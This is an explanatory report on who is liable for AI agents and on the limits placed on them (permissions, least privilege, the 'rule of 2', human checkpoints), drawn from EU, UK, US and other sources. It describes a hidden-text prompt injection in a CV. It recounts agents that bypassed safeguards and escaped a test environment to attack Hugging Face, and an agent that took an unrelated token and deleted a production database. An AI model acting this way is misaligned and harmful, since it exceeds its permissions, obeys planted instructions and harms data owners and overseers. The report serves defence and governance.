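Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives advice on dividing responsibilities within an organisation and with outside companies. Internally, senior leaders set the goals and permitted uses, product teams design and test the agent, security staff set the protections, and users follow the rules for using it. The organisation should also settle responsibilities with model developers, agent providers and tool suppliers, particularly in contracts that cover security, performance and data protection. The recruitment employer, for example, might require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, or to help trace a wrongful rejection.

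Such contracts can fill the gaps that Article 25(4) leaves, but a small employer can rarely renegotiate a large model company's standard terms. Contracts also generally bind only the companies that sign them, so the rejected candidate may be unable to enforce a promise that the vendor made to the employer.

NIST's Govern function is similar but less detailed about agents. Under it, an organisation should set clear lines of responsibility and have its executives answer for decisions about developing and deploying AI. It should also have policies for third-party risks and contingency plans for failures in third-party data or systems. Each company applies the function to itself, so the vendor could record that customers check rejections while the employer records that the vendor has tested them, and both sets of records would look complete.

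Management guidance often recommends a named human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that this can shift blame onto an employee who approved a system but did not design it, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who used the phrase in 2019 for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. Its evidence includes a study based on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions made by AI systems. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they give employers a good reason to choose an owner who has the authority to switch the agent off and is more than a contact person.

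### Personal data and the controller

Data protection law has long divided responsibility between controllers and processors. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is the controller for the job applications it receives, and the vendor is normally its processor. If the vendor also uses the applications to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use.

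The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, applied this reasoning to agents in general guidance it published in 2026. It concluded that an agent's processing remains attributable to the controller. The agent is a means of processing data and has no legal personality, so it cannot take on the controller's role. If the recruitment agent searches candidates' social media accounts, the employer answers for the search even if nobody there asked for it.

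The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes much the same position. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO reasons that organisations can still control which actions an agent may take and which information it can reach. An employer that did not choose the particular search still chose to give the agent access to social media. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes compliance with data protection law as a minimum for developers as well as deployers, so the vendor cannot leave compliance entirely to its customers.

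In October 2026 the ICO asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It was responding to reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and in some cases reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

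The ICO has not found anyone in breach through these enquiries. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that the ICO acknowledges in the same announcement that it thinks current methods of training models make compliance with the law technically difficult, and that it is raising this with the government. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to help it prepare guidance and a statutory code. The call closes on 20 November, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). Employers know they are responsible but still lack detailed advice on what the ICO considers adequate control.

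The candidate can also seek compensation under EU and UK data protection law. Relying on another person's file could breach the requirement that personal data be accurate. If an infringement caused the loss, the candidate can claim from the controller, and also from a processor that broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for the full amount and can recover a share from the others, so the candidate needs to identify only one of them.

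### The UK regulators' joint position

The ICO is also one of the four regulators in the DRCF, whose joint statement of 30 October 2026 concerns personal AI agents. The statement explains how existing law applies, describes the work under way at each regulator and sets out their plans for cooperation, but it creates no new duty.

According to the letter of 16 November to the Chancellor, the ministers responsible for digital policy and business, and the minister for AI, companies should approach regulators "early and openly" about personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that some firms have done so but that engagement has been inconsistent across the regulators. Loosemore adds that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A regulator can tell a company that consumer law applies to its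 shopping agent, but nobody in government has said what happens when a personal agent makes a mistake in a benefit claim.

A single agent may also concern several of these regulators. Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data inside a streaming service, which could involve all four. The regulators would have to decide who acts first and avoid giving the company conflicting instructions. Ashurst also points to what the DRCF's March paper called the "many hands" problem: when errors pass between model providers, system providers and deployers, businesses and consumers find it hard to tell who is responsible.

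The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave the most practical instructions so far in its March 2026 guidance on agents and consumer law. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains that the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review how their agents handle pricing information, refunds and complaints. If an agent produces unlawful results, the business must correct its workflow promptly. These instructions apply to the business that deals with the customer, so a shop cannot wait for its software supplier to accept blame before fixing a refund agent.

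### Product liability in the EU

None of these regulatory duties guarantees that an injured person is compensated. A person harmed by a high-risk system can complain to an authority under the AI Act, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI and withdrew it in 2025, so such claims still depend on national law.

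The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers part of the gap. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. An agent's model could be such a component, and so could an online service that the agent needs to function. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from any of them.

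A defect is difficult to prove in an agent whose behaviour depends on a model with billions of parameters. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut this presumption.

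For users of agents, the directive's weakness is the limited range of damage it covers. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Individuals also cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, which are the harms a recruitment agent is most likely to cause.

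| What happens | Claim under the revised directive | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment agent rejects a candidate because of the wrong file | No, if the loss is only financial | Data protection law; equality law if the rejection was discriminatory |
| A personal agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective | Contract with the seller |
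| An agent that controls a heating system injures a resident | Yes, if the agent was defective | National negligence law |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer database | No | Contracts with the suppliers; negligence law in some countries |

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. Parties may well dispute which rules govern an agent that was on sale in November 2026 and received a new model in January 2027. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could.

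### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two areas of law that were not written for AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms the community at large.

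The state alleges that hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

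The California Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Under this theory, the wrong is OpenAI's decision to run the tests as it did, so the argument does not depend on whether an agent can act by its own will. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, a claim that depends on what the company told people, regardless of what the agents did.

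OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The reply will not help much if the problem was well known, since a known danger is foreseeable. An argument that its precautions matched those of the rest of the industry might help OpenAI. The parties will probably also dispute whether public nuisance covers break-ins during software testing, because courts have more often applied it to matters such as pollution.

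Barmann reports that California wants damages from OpenAI, but the complaint's title doesn't mention them. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, says the state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

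A group of non-profits has sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction and cites incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. Both lawsuits are against companies that built the models. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also ran the agents and controlled the environment they escaped from, so it is unusually easy to say whose agents they were.

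### Which agent acted and who is answerable

Technical identity systems are meant to make it easier to tell which agent acted. A calendar service, for example, might receive a signed credential showing that a recruitment agent made a request from an employer's account. Such protocols arguably establish which agent acted but not who is legally answerable. The credential would not show whether the employer had changed the agent's intended purpose, who decided how to use the candidates' data, or whether a defect came from the model or the vendor's software. Legal responsibility depends on those facts, so different companies could be liable for the actions of two agents with identical credentials.

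US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, meaning advisers who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A registry alone would only help consumers find an agent's operator, while the fiduciary requirement would add a legal duty owed to them.

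The main reply to the attribution argument is that, under existing law, courts and regulators can already treat the deployer as responsible for the tools it uses. A Canadian tribunal did this in 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. It held the airline responsible because the information was on its website, regardless of how the chatbot had produced it.

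The US Federal Trade Commission has also taken the position that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that criminal hacking laws extend that far. Such offences usually require that a person meant to gain unauthorised access, and a company whose agent broke into a system during a routine task can deny that anyone meant to.

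Holding the employer responsible for the agent works well for a rejected candidate, who can pursue the employer and leave it to recover money from its suppliers. The employer also chose to use the agent and can turn it off. Requiring the candidate to investigate the software first would be much worse. The difficulty arises after the employer has paid and tries to recover the money.

Control over an agent can be split among several companies, as an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem in April. Without being told to fix it, the agent took a cloud access token from a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume containing the production database. PocketOS had the token in its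 files, Cursor had built the agent, Anthropic had trained the model, and the cloud provider's system had accepted the deletion. Any of the four might have prevented the loss by changing its own part, but none controlled all the parts.

PocketOS's customers could still bring claims against PocketOS under their contracts. PocketOS would then have to recover the money from larger suppliers, whose terms usually limit what they owe. It would also have to prove what went wrong inside systems it did not build. Under the deployer rule, customers would know whom to hold responsible, but a small company would bear costs it could only partly have prevented.

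The rule weakens further when there is no single deployer. An employer might deploy a scheduling agent that negotiates with a candidate's personal agent, used for private purposes, through a booking platform run by another company. The two agents might agree on an interview that neither the employer nor the candidate knows about. The employer, the candidate and the platform company could each show that their own part worked as designed. A court would have to decide which of them should have anticipated the combination, and identity records would only help it reconstruct the messages.

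Courts can also extend responsibility from the business that uses a system to the company that supplies it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software employers used to screen applicants. The judge accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling only let the case continue, but recruitment vendors in the United States can no longer assume that only their customers can be sued.

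Model developers are harder to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that important liability gaps remain for agents, especially on the developers' side. A developer can argue that it sold a general tool and did not choose the task, the permissions or the data. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a related argument as a commissioner in 2024, when he objected to penalising the company Rytr for offering a writing tool that others could use to create fake reviews. The argument is persuasive when a customer misuses a tool, but much less so when the customer gives an ordinary instruction and the model searches for a password on its own, because the developer is then probably best placed to prevent it.

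## Limits on what an agent may reach and do

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so if the cloud access token it found had not allowed deletions. Much of the security advice for agents concerns limits like this, which an organisation can set before an agent starts work.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a recruiter tells the recruitment agent to draw up a shortlist for an accounts post. The agent's model generates a tool call to open one application, and ordinary software passes the call to the employer's records service. Before returning anything, the service has to establish which agent sent the request, on whose authority, and whether that authority covers this application.

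The agent's request includes a token, a short piece of signed data from the employer's identity system. The token identifies the agent, and the service authenticates the agent by checking that the token is genuine. The token also identifies the recruiter, because the agent has no authority of its own and is using part of the recruiter's. Security engineers call such a token a delegated credential. The recruiter can open personnel files, salary records and applications from past years, but the token covers only applications for the accounts post and expires after an hour.

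The service then decides whether to allow the request, a step called authorisation. It checks that the token is still valid, that the identity system issued it for this service, and that the file is an application for the accounts post. The request passes all three checks, so the service returns the file and logs that the agent opened it on the recruiter's behalf.

Later the agent finds two people with the same name and requests an old file that might tell them apart. The token doesn't cover old files, so the service refuses. The model receives the refusal as text, and the agent can continue without the file or ask the recruiter. This refusal would have prevented the wrongful rejection in the earlier example, where the agent relied on another person's file.

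Least privilege is the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. An employer that wants a hiring agent to consult candidates' old files has to give up some of the protection this provides. The records service can check whether the agent may open a file, but not whether the file belongs to the right candidate.

Many organisations skip these steps, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity. People share their passwords with agents, so the log shows the recruiter opening a file that the agent opened. Developers give agents API keys, which are fixed codes that let software use a service. These keys usually stay valid for a long time and give anyone with a copy access to the whole service. Developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account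 can reach everything the employee can.

These problems are not new, and NIST recommends starting with existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a service grant software limited access without giving it the user's password. SPIFFE gives running programs their own cryptographic identities. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, requires the sender of a token to prove that it holds a matching key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. These measures suit a company that runs its own agents, but a shop has little control over an agent that a customer brings. If the customer has shared a password with the agent, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

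Delegation becomes harder when the recruitment agent passes work to a scheduling agent. The scheduling agent doesn't need the application, so it should receive narrower authority than the recruitment agent has. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the details of an authorisation along such a chain and help narrow it at each handover. Without something similar, vendors tend to pass on the original token because that is the easiest way to make the product work.

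### Limits chosen before deployment

Singapore's framework for agentic AI treats permissions as a planning decision. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's action-space by giving it only the tools and data its task requires. They can also limit its autonomy by making it follow a set procedure, and limit the damage from a malfunction by running it in a closed environment with little network access.

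The employer could allow the recruitment agent to read current applications, write to a ranking table and propose times in one calendar. It could withhold web search, personnel files and the ability to delete records. It could also fix the order of work so that the agent finishes the ranking before it drafts any email. These limits would make the agent less flexible, but flexibility matters little in this job.

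This approach assumes that the employer knows in advance what the task will require. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, but leaves the question open. An agent with too little access stops halfway through the task, but if the employer grants everything it might conceivably need, the limits achieve very little.

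The employer could instead start the agent with a small set of permissions and add short-lived ones when a step requires them. A person or an automatic rule then has to approve each addition. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" without reading them, which is a problem of human oversight. Automatic rules can handle routine additions, but whoever writes them has to anticipate when more access is reasonable, so some of the original difficulty remains.

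Booth and colleagues also ask in the concept paper how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined. A manager might be entitled to see a team calendar with an entry marked "appointment" and, separately, a list of clinic visits without names. An agent that reads both could work out which employee is ill. Each tool call would pass its check, yet the answer might contain something the manager has no right to know, so applying least privilege to single calls doesn't solve the problem.

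### Limits inside and outside the model

A vendor can try to restrict an agent by giving the model an instruction, such as "never open personnel files", or by having the records service refuse the request. The instruction takes less work to set up and covers things that are hard to express as permissions, such as tone or fairness. But a language model processes its instructions together with everything else it reads, and it can prioritize the wrong text.

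In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will process. For example, a job applicant could add white text on a white background to a CV, telling the agent to rank the applicant first and email the other candidates' details to an outside address. A recruiter would not see the text, but the model would read it. Vendors train models to resist such instructions, and the models have improved, but training cannot guarantee that a model will resist a new version of the attack.

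The records service compares each request with a list of permissions and doesn't interpret the CV, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. If the agent's email tool can send messages only to the address on each application, the injected instruction to send data elsewhere fails even when the model follows it. The vendor can also test the restriction by sending forbidden requests and confirming that the service refuses them. The result still holds after the vendor replaces the model.

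External limits have weaknesses too. The applicant's other instruction, to rank the application first, would pass every permission check because ranking is the agent's job. The software that enforces the limits may also contain faults, and NIST notes that even a strictly limited agent may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. The agent in the PocketOS case found such a credential. An employer therefore has to secure the other credentials on its systems as well as the one it gives the agent.

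### What Article 15 asks of a high-risk agent

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article lists attacks that may require them, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Hidden text in a CV would fit the description of such an input.

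Article 15 doesn't mention least privilege, tokens or agent identity. Nannini and colleagues argue that these follow from its requirement anyway, because a standard that applies the article to systems with tools must address how their architecture manages privileges. They list minimising privileges outside the generative model among the main cybersecurity challenges for agents. Their reasoning is persuasive for a recruitment agent that reads messages from strangers. It would be hard to defend such an agent as appropriately secure if its only protection were a sentence in its instructions.

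Vendors will look for details in prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. At the start of 2026 it was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies aimed to finish the set of AI standards by the end of that year. Nannini and colleagues add that security researchers published detailed classifications of attacks on agents too late for the working drafts to reflect them. A vendor could comply with the first edition and still miss some known attacks.

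Article 15's cybersecurity wording also concerns attacks by outsiders, and nobody attacked the agent in the PocketOS case. The article's robustness requirement may fit better because it covers resilience to errors and faults, particularly those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. A lawyer could dispute whether an agent that uses a working credential has made an "error". The distinction may not matter much to vendors, since a token with narrow permissions protects against both attackers and agents that go beyond their task.

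Until these requirements apply, the employer's main European security duty comes from data protection law, which requires controllers and processors to protect personal data in proportion to the risk.

### The Spanish authority's rule of 2

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives more specific advice on this duty. Under its "rule of 2", as Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* summarises it, an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action without human oversight. The rule resembles one that Meta published for developers in October 2025, which lets an unsupervised agent have any two of three similar properties in one session.

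Uncontrolled input lets an attacker give the agent instructions, access to sensitive data gives the attacker something to steal, and automatic action lets the attacker send that data out or do damage before anyone notices. If any of these is missing, the attack becomes much less useful.

The recruitment agent has all three. It reads documents that strangers wrote, it handles applications that may reveal a disability or a trade union membership, and it sends emails without waiting for anyone. The employer could change any of them:

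| Change | Effect on the recruitment agent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter sends every email | The agent only prepares its work | A tired recruiter may send whatever the agent drafted |
| The agent loses access to personnel files and other vacancies | An attack exposes less | Applications are themselves sensitive |
| Applicants choose from fixed answers in a form | Hidden instructions have nowhere to go | The employer can no longer read CVs or cover letters |

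Restricting the agent's data reduces the harm but doesn't satisfy the rule, because the agent still needs the applications to assess applicants. Having applicants pick their answers from drop-down menus would satisfy it, but few employers would want to choose an accountant that way. The remaining option is for a person to approve the agent's emails, which takes up some of the time the employer hoped to save. The employer could keep part of that saving by letting the agent send harmless messages without approval, such as a standard confirmation that an application has arrived.

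The vendor might prefer to split the work between two agents. One would read the applications and produce only a score, and could not contact anyone. The other would receive names, addresses and scores and send the emails, but never see text written by an applicant. Neither agent would have all three properties. But candidates reply to invitations, and if the second agent reads a reply such as "Could we do Thursday instead?", it is taking uncontrolled input. A booking page with fixed times would avoid that.

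The split protects the data quite well, because the reading agent has no email tool and injected text can't make it send the other applications to anyone. The split does much less to keep the outcome fair. A hidden instruction can still raise one applicant's score, and the other agent will then invite that person and reject a better applicant. Each agent satisfies the rule, but together they still make an automatic decision based on a stranger's text. The employer should therefore apply the rule to the whole chain, including every agent that acts on another's output. The AEPD also asks for filtering between an agent's components, and allowing only a number to pass between the two agents is a strict form of that.

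The rule also doesn't address mistakes that happen without an attacker. For example, a recruitment agent without internet access or an email tool can still favor younger applicants. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) points out that the AEPD's guidance isn't an enforcement ruling. Authorities in other countries don't have to follow it, but it interprets the GDPR, which applies across the EU. An employer can also check its agent against the rule in an afternoon.

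### NIST's programme for agents

American work on the same problems is broader and less finished. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. The programme imposes no duties on anyone. It has three strands: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, support for open-source protocols that agents use to communicate, and research on agent security and identity. Its stated aims include wide adoption of agents and American dominance in the technology.

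The concept paper on identity belongs to this programme. It comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples from commercial products. Booth and colleagues propose to explore five areas:

- identifying agents so that access systems can distinguish them from people
- authorising what they do
- linking them to the users who delegate authority to them
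- logging their actions
- tracking where their prompts and data came from

The last of these can help defend against prompt injection, because a system that can identify text as coming from an applicant can check the resulting tool call more strictly.

The proposed project covers agents that companies run on their own systems and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. It would therefore not cover a job candidate's personal agent that negotiates an interview time with the employer's agent, although the employer knows even less about the candidate's agent than about its own.

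The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online hub for further material, but the centre has yet to develop a project description. It intends to produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory. In the meantime, NIST staff have published two posts. The first, from August, covers poor identity practices. Booth and three colleagues published the sequel, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. It covers how to design identity systems for agents.

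NIST is also planning security controls for agents. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies use voluntarily. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, adapted from a standard baseline. An overlay for agents could save each agency from working out for itself how a rule written for employee accounts applies to software that plans its own work.

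NIST has proposed one control overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both as proposals on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project to comply with the president's order on terminology. The only overlay with a published outline covers predictive AI rather than agents. In September, NIST (2026) published related final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, apparently the document that its August post had cited as a draft.

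| NIST's work | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | February 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 2 April |
| Posts on agent identity | 27 August and 27 October 2026 | Published as informal advice |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | 15 September 2026 | Final; not limited to agents |
| Practice guide on agent identity | No date | Planned |
| Overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems | Concept paper of August 2025 | Proposed |

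An American employer can use the token guidelines now and treat the posts as sensible advice, but it can't yet follow a NIST standard for agent permissions.

### Joint advice from cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its notice, CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, lists privilege escalation among the new risks. Privilege escalation occurs when an agent, or someone controlling it, obtains more access than the organisation intended.

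TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, particularly to sensitive data or critical systems, and to begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The recruitment agent would be a poor first project by this measure. The employer might start with an agent that answers staff questions about the holiday policy, and use agents more widely once it has seen how well its permissions and logs work.

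They also recommend that every agent have a distinct identity, narrow privileges and strong authentication, and that it be continuously verified afterwards. Enterprise Security Tech describes one of their scenarios, in which an attacker takes over an agent with excessive permissions and uses it to approve payments or change contracts. The audit log looks normal because the agent had permission. A distinct identity helps investigators identify which agent approved the payments, but only narrower permissions would have prevented the payments.

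According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, the guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools and permissions. It therefore already covers a type of system for which NIST has only proposed an overlay. It is mainly for critical infrastructure and defence, but its advice on identity and access applies equally well to an employer's personnel records. It also partly fills a gap in Britain, where the regulators' autumn statements concentrated on personal agents and financial products. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the guidance with five other agencies, so British employers have official security advice for the agents they run themselves.

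### Named controls and required results

The instruments differ most clearly when applied to a specific case, such as an employer letting its recruitment agent log in with a recruiter's own password. NIST's August post warns against exactly this. The six agencies' advice on distinct identities also rules it out, and IMDA's advice on minimum access counts against it, since the password gives the agent far more access than it needs. None of this advice is binding.

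The AI Act is binding but has no provision on shared passwords. Article 15 concerns the vendor's design, but the mistake here is the employer's. Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority would probably look first at the vendor's instructions, which the employer must follow. If the instructions required a separate account for the agent, the employer would be in breach. If they did not mention accounts, the authority might ask whether a product that works so readily with a borrowed password was secure enough to sell.

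Data protection law in both the EU and the UK applies more directly to the employer. A regulator would still have to show that sharing the password was inadequate security for the risk, and the employer could dispute what counts as adequate. Published advice from national security agencies would make that argument harder to win.

Lawmakers have a good reason to require results rather than specific technologies. Several of the specifications NIST recommends are still changing, and a statute that named a kind of token in 2024 might already require vendors to use an outdated one. But a small vendor can't test its product against the word "appropriate". It needs specific checks, such as whether each agent has its own account, whether the agent's tokens expire, and whether the records service blocks access to files outside the task. For now, it has to take these checks from voluntary documents,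 and following them gives it no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

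## Human approval, supervision and stopping

Permissions don't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, such as rejecting someone based on another person's file. Governments expect people to catch such mistakes and call this human oversight, but the phrase covers three different jobs: approving the agent's actions, supervising it and stopping it.

A recruiter can approve an AI agent's action beforehand by reading a draft rejection and deciding whether it goes out. A supervisor can watch the agent's work during the day and step in when something looks odd. Someone can also stop the agent and reverse what it did, by halting it at noon and withdrawing the morning's invitations. An employer can do one of these well and still fail at the others. For example, a stop button doesn't help a candidate who has already read the rejection, and a careful approver never sees the actions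 that nobody asked them to approve.

### What the AI Act asks of the vendor and the employer

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns supervision and stopping. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the agent with a stop button or a "similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

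Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Under Article 14 alone, a recruitment agent might therefore send rejections without anyone approving each one, provided the employer's staff can oversee it effectively in some other way.

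In a stricter but non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. It prefers this to review after the event, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. But AESIA also acknowledges that the volume of actions often makes individual approval impossible, and it doesn't say what an employer should do when such approval is recommended but impossible.

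Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to pause the agent would probably lack the authority. The employer must also monitor the agent as the vendor's instructions describe. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The employer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes, and the article sets no number of reviewers or minimum time per decision.

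Until these articles apply in December 2027, the main European rule on automatic rejections is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts and specific legislation. European data protection authorities say that a token approval doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer must be able to change the decision. If a recruiter clicks through 300 rejections in ten minutes, those rejections may therefore still count as solely automated. The UK loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept a right to human intervention.

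### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a task where the agent must wait for a human decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents and identifies checkpoints as the only category that pauses the agent for such a decision.

IMDA advises organisations to place checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. Users may add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications. A strict reading would cover every email the recruitment agent sends, including confirmation that an application has arrived. Most employers would sensibly limit the checkpoint to rejections and invitations.

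In one of IMDA's case studies, X0PA, which sells hiring software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains them to spot cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. Another company, Dayos, sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Asking whether a person can realistically review each step is useful for any employer, because it means considering the reviewers' time before deploying the agent.

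IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer of a complex plan may need to edit it. When the risk is high, IMDA suggests asking for a written reason, which would make it harder to reject requests without thinking but would also make each rejection take longer.

NIST's framework describes oversight in more general terms. It says organisations should define who oversees an AI system, document the oversight process, and have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework doesn't specify which actions need approval or how quickly a system must stop.

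Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024, are also voluntary. Under fairness, they ask businesses to consider involving people at appropriate moments, so that an AI system doesn't produce unfair results by deciding alone. Under safety, they ask businesses to keep AI under human control to a degree that suits the likelihood and seriousness of harm, with monitoring where necessary. An employer in Tokyo could reasonably conclude that a person should check rejections, but the guidelines let the employer decide when.

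### What review costs in a day

Suppose the recruitment agent handles 400 applications a day and takes 12 actions on each, which makes 4,800 actions. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing all of them would take 40 hours, or a full eight-hour day for five recruiters. Recruiters working without the agent would need the same 40 hours if they spent six minutes on each application, so the agent would save no recruiter time.

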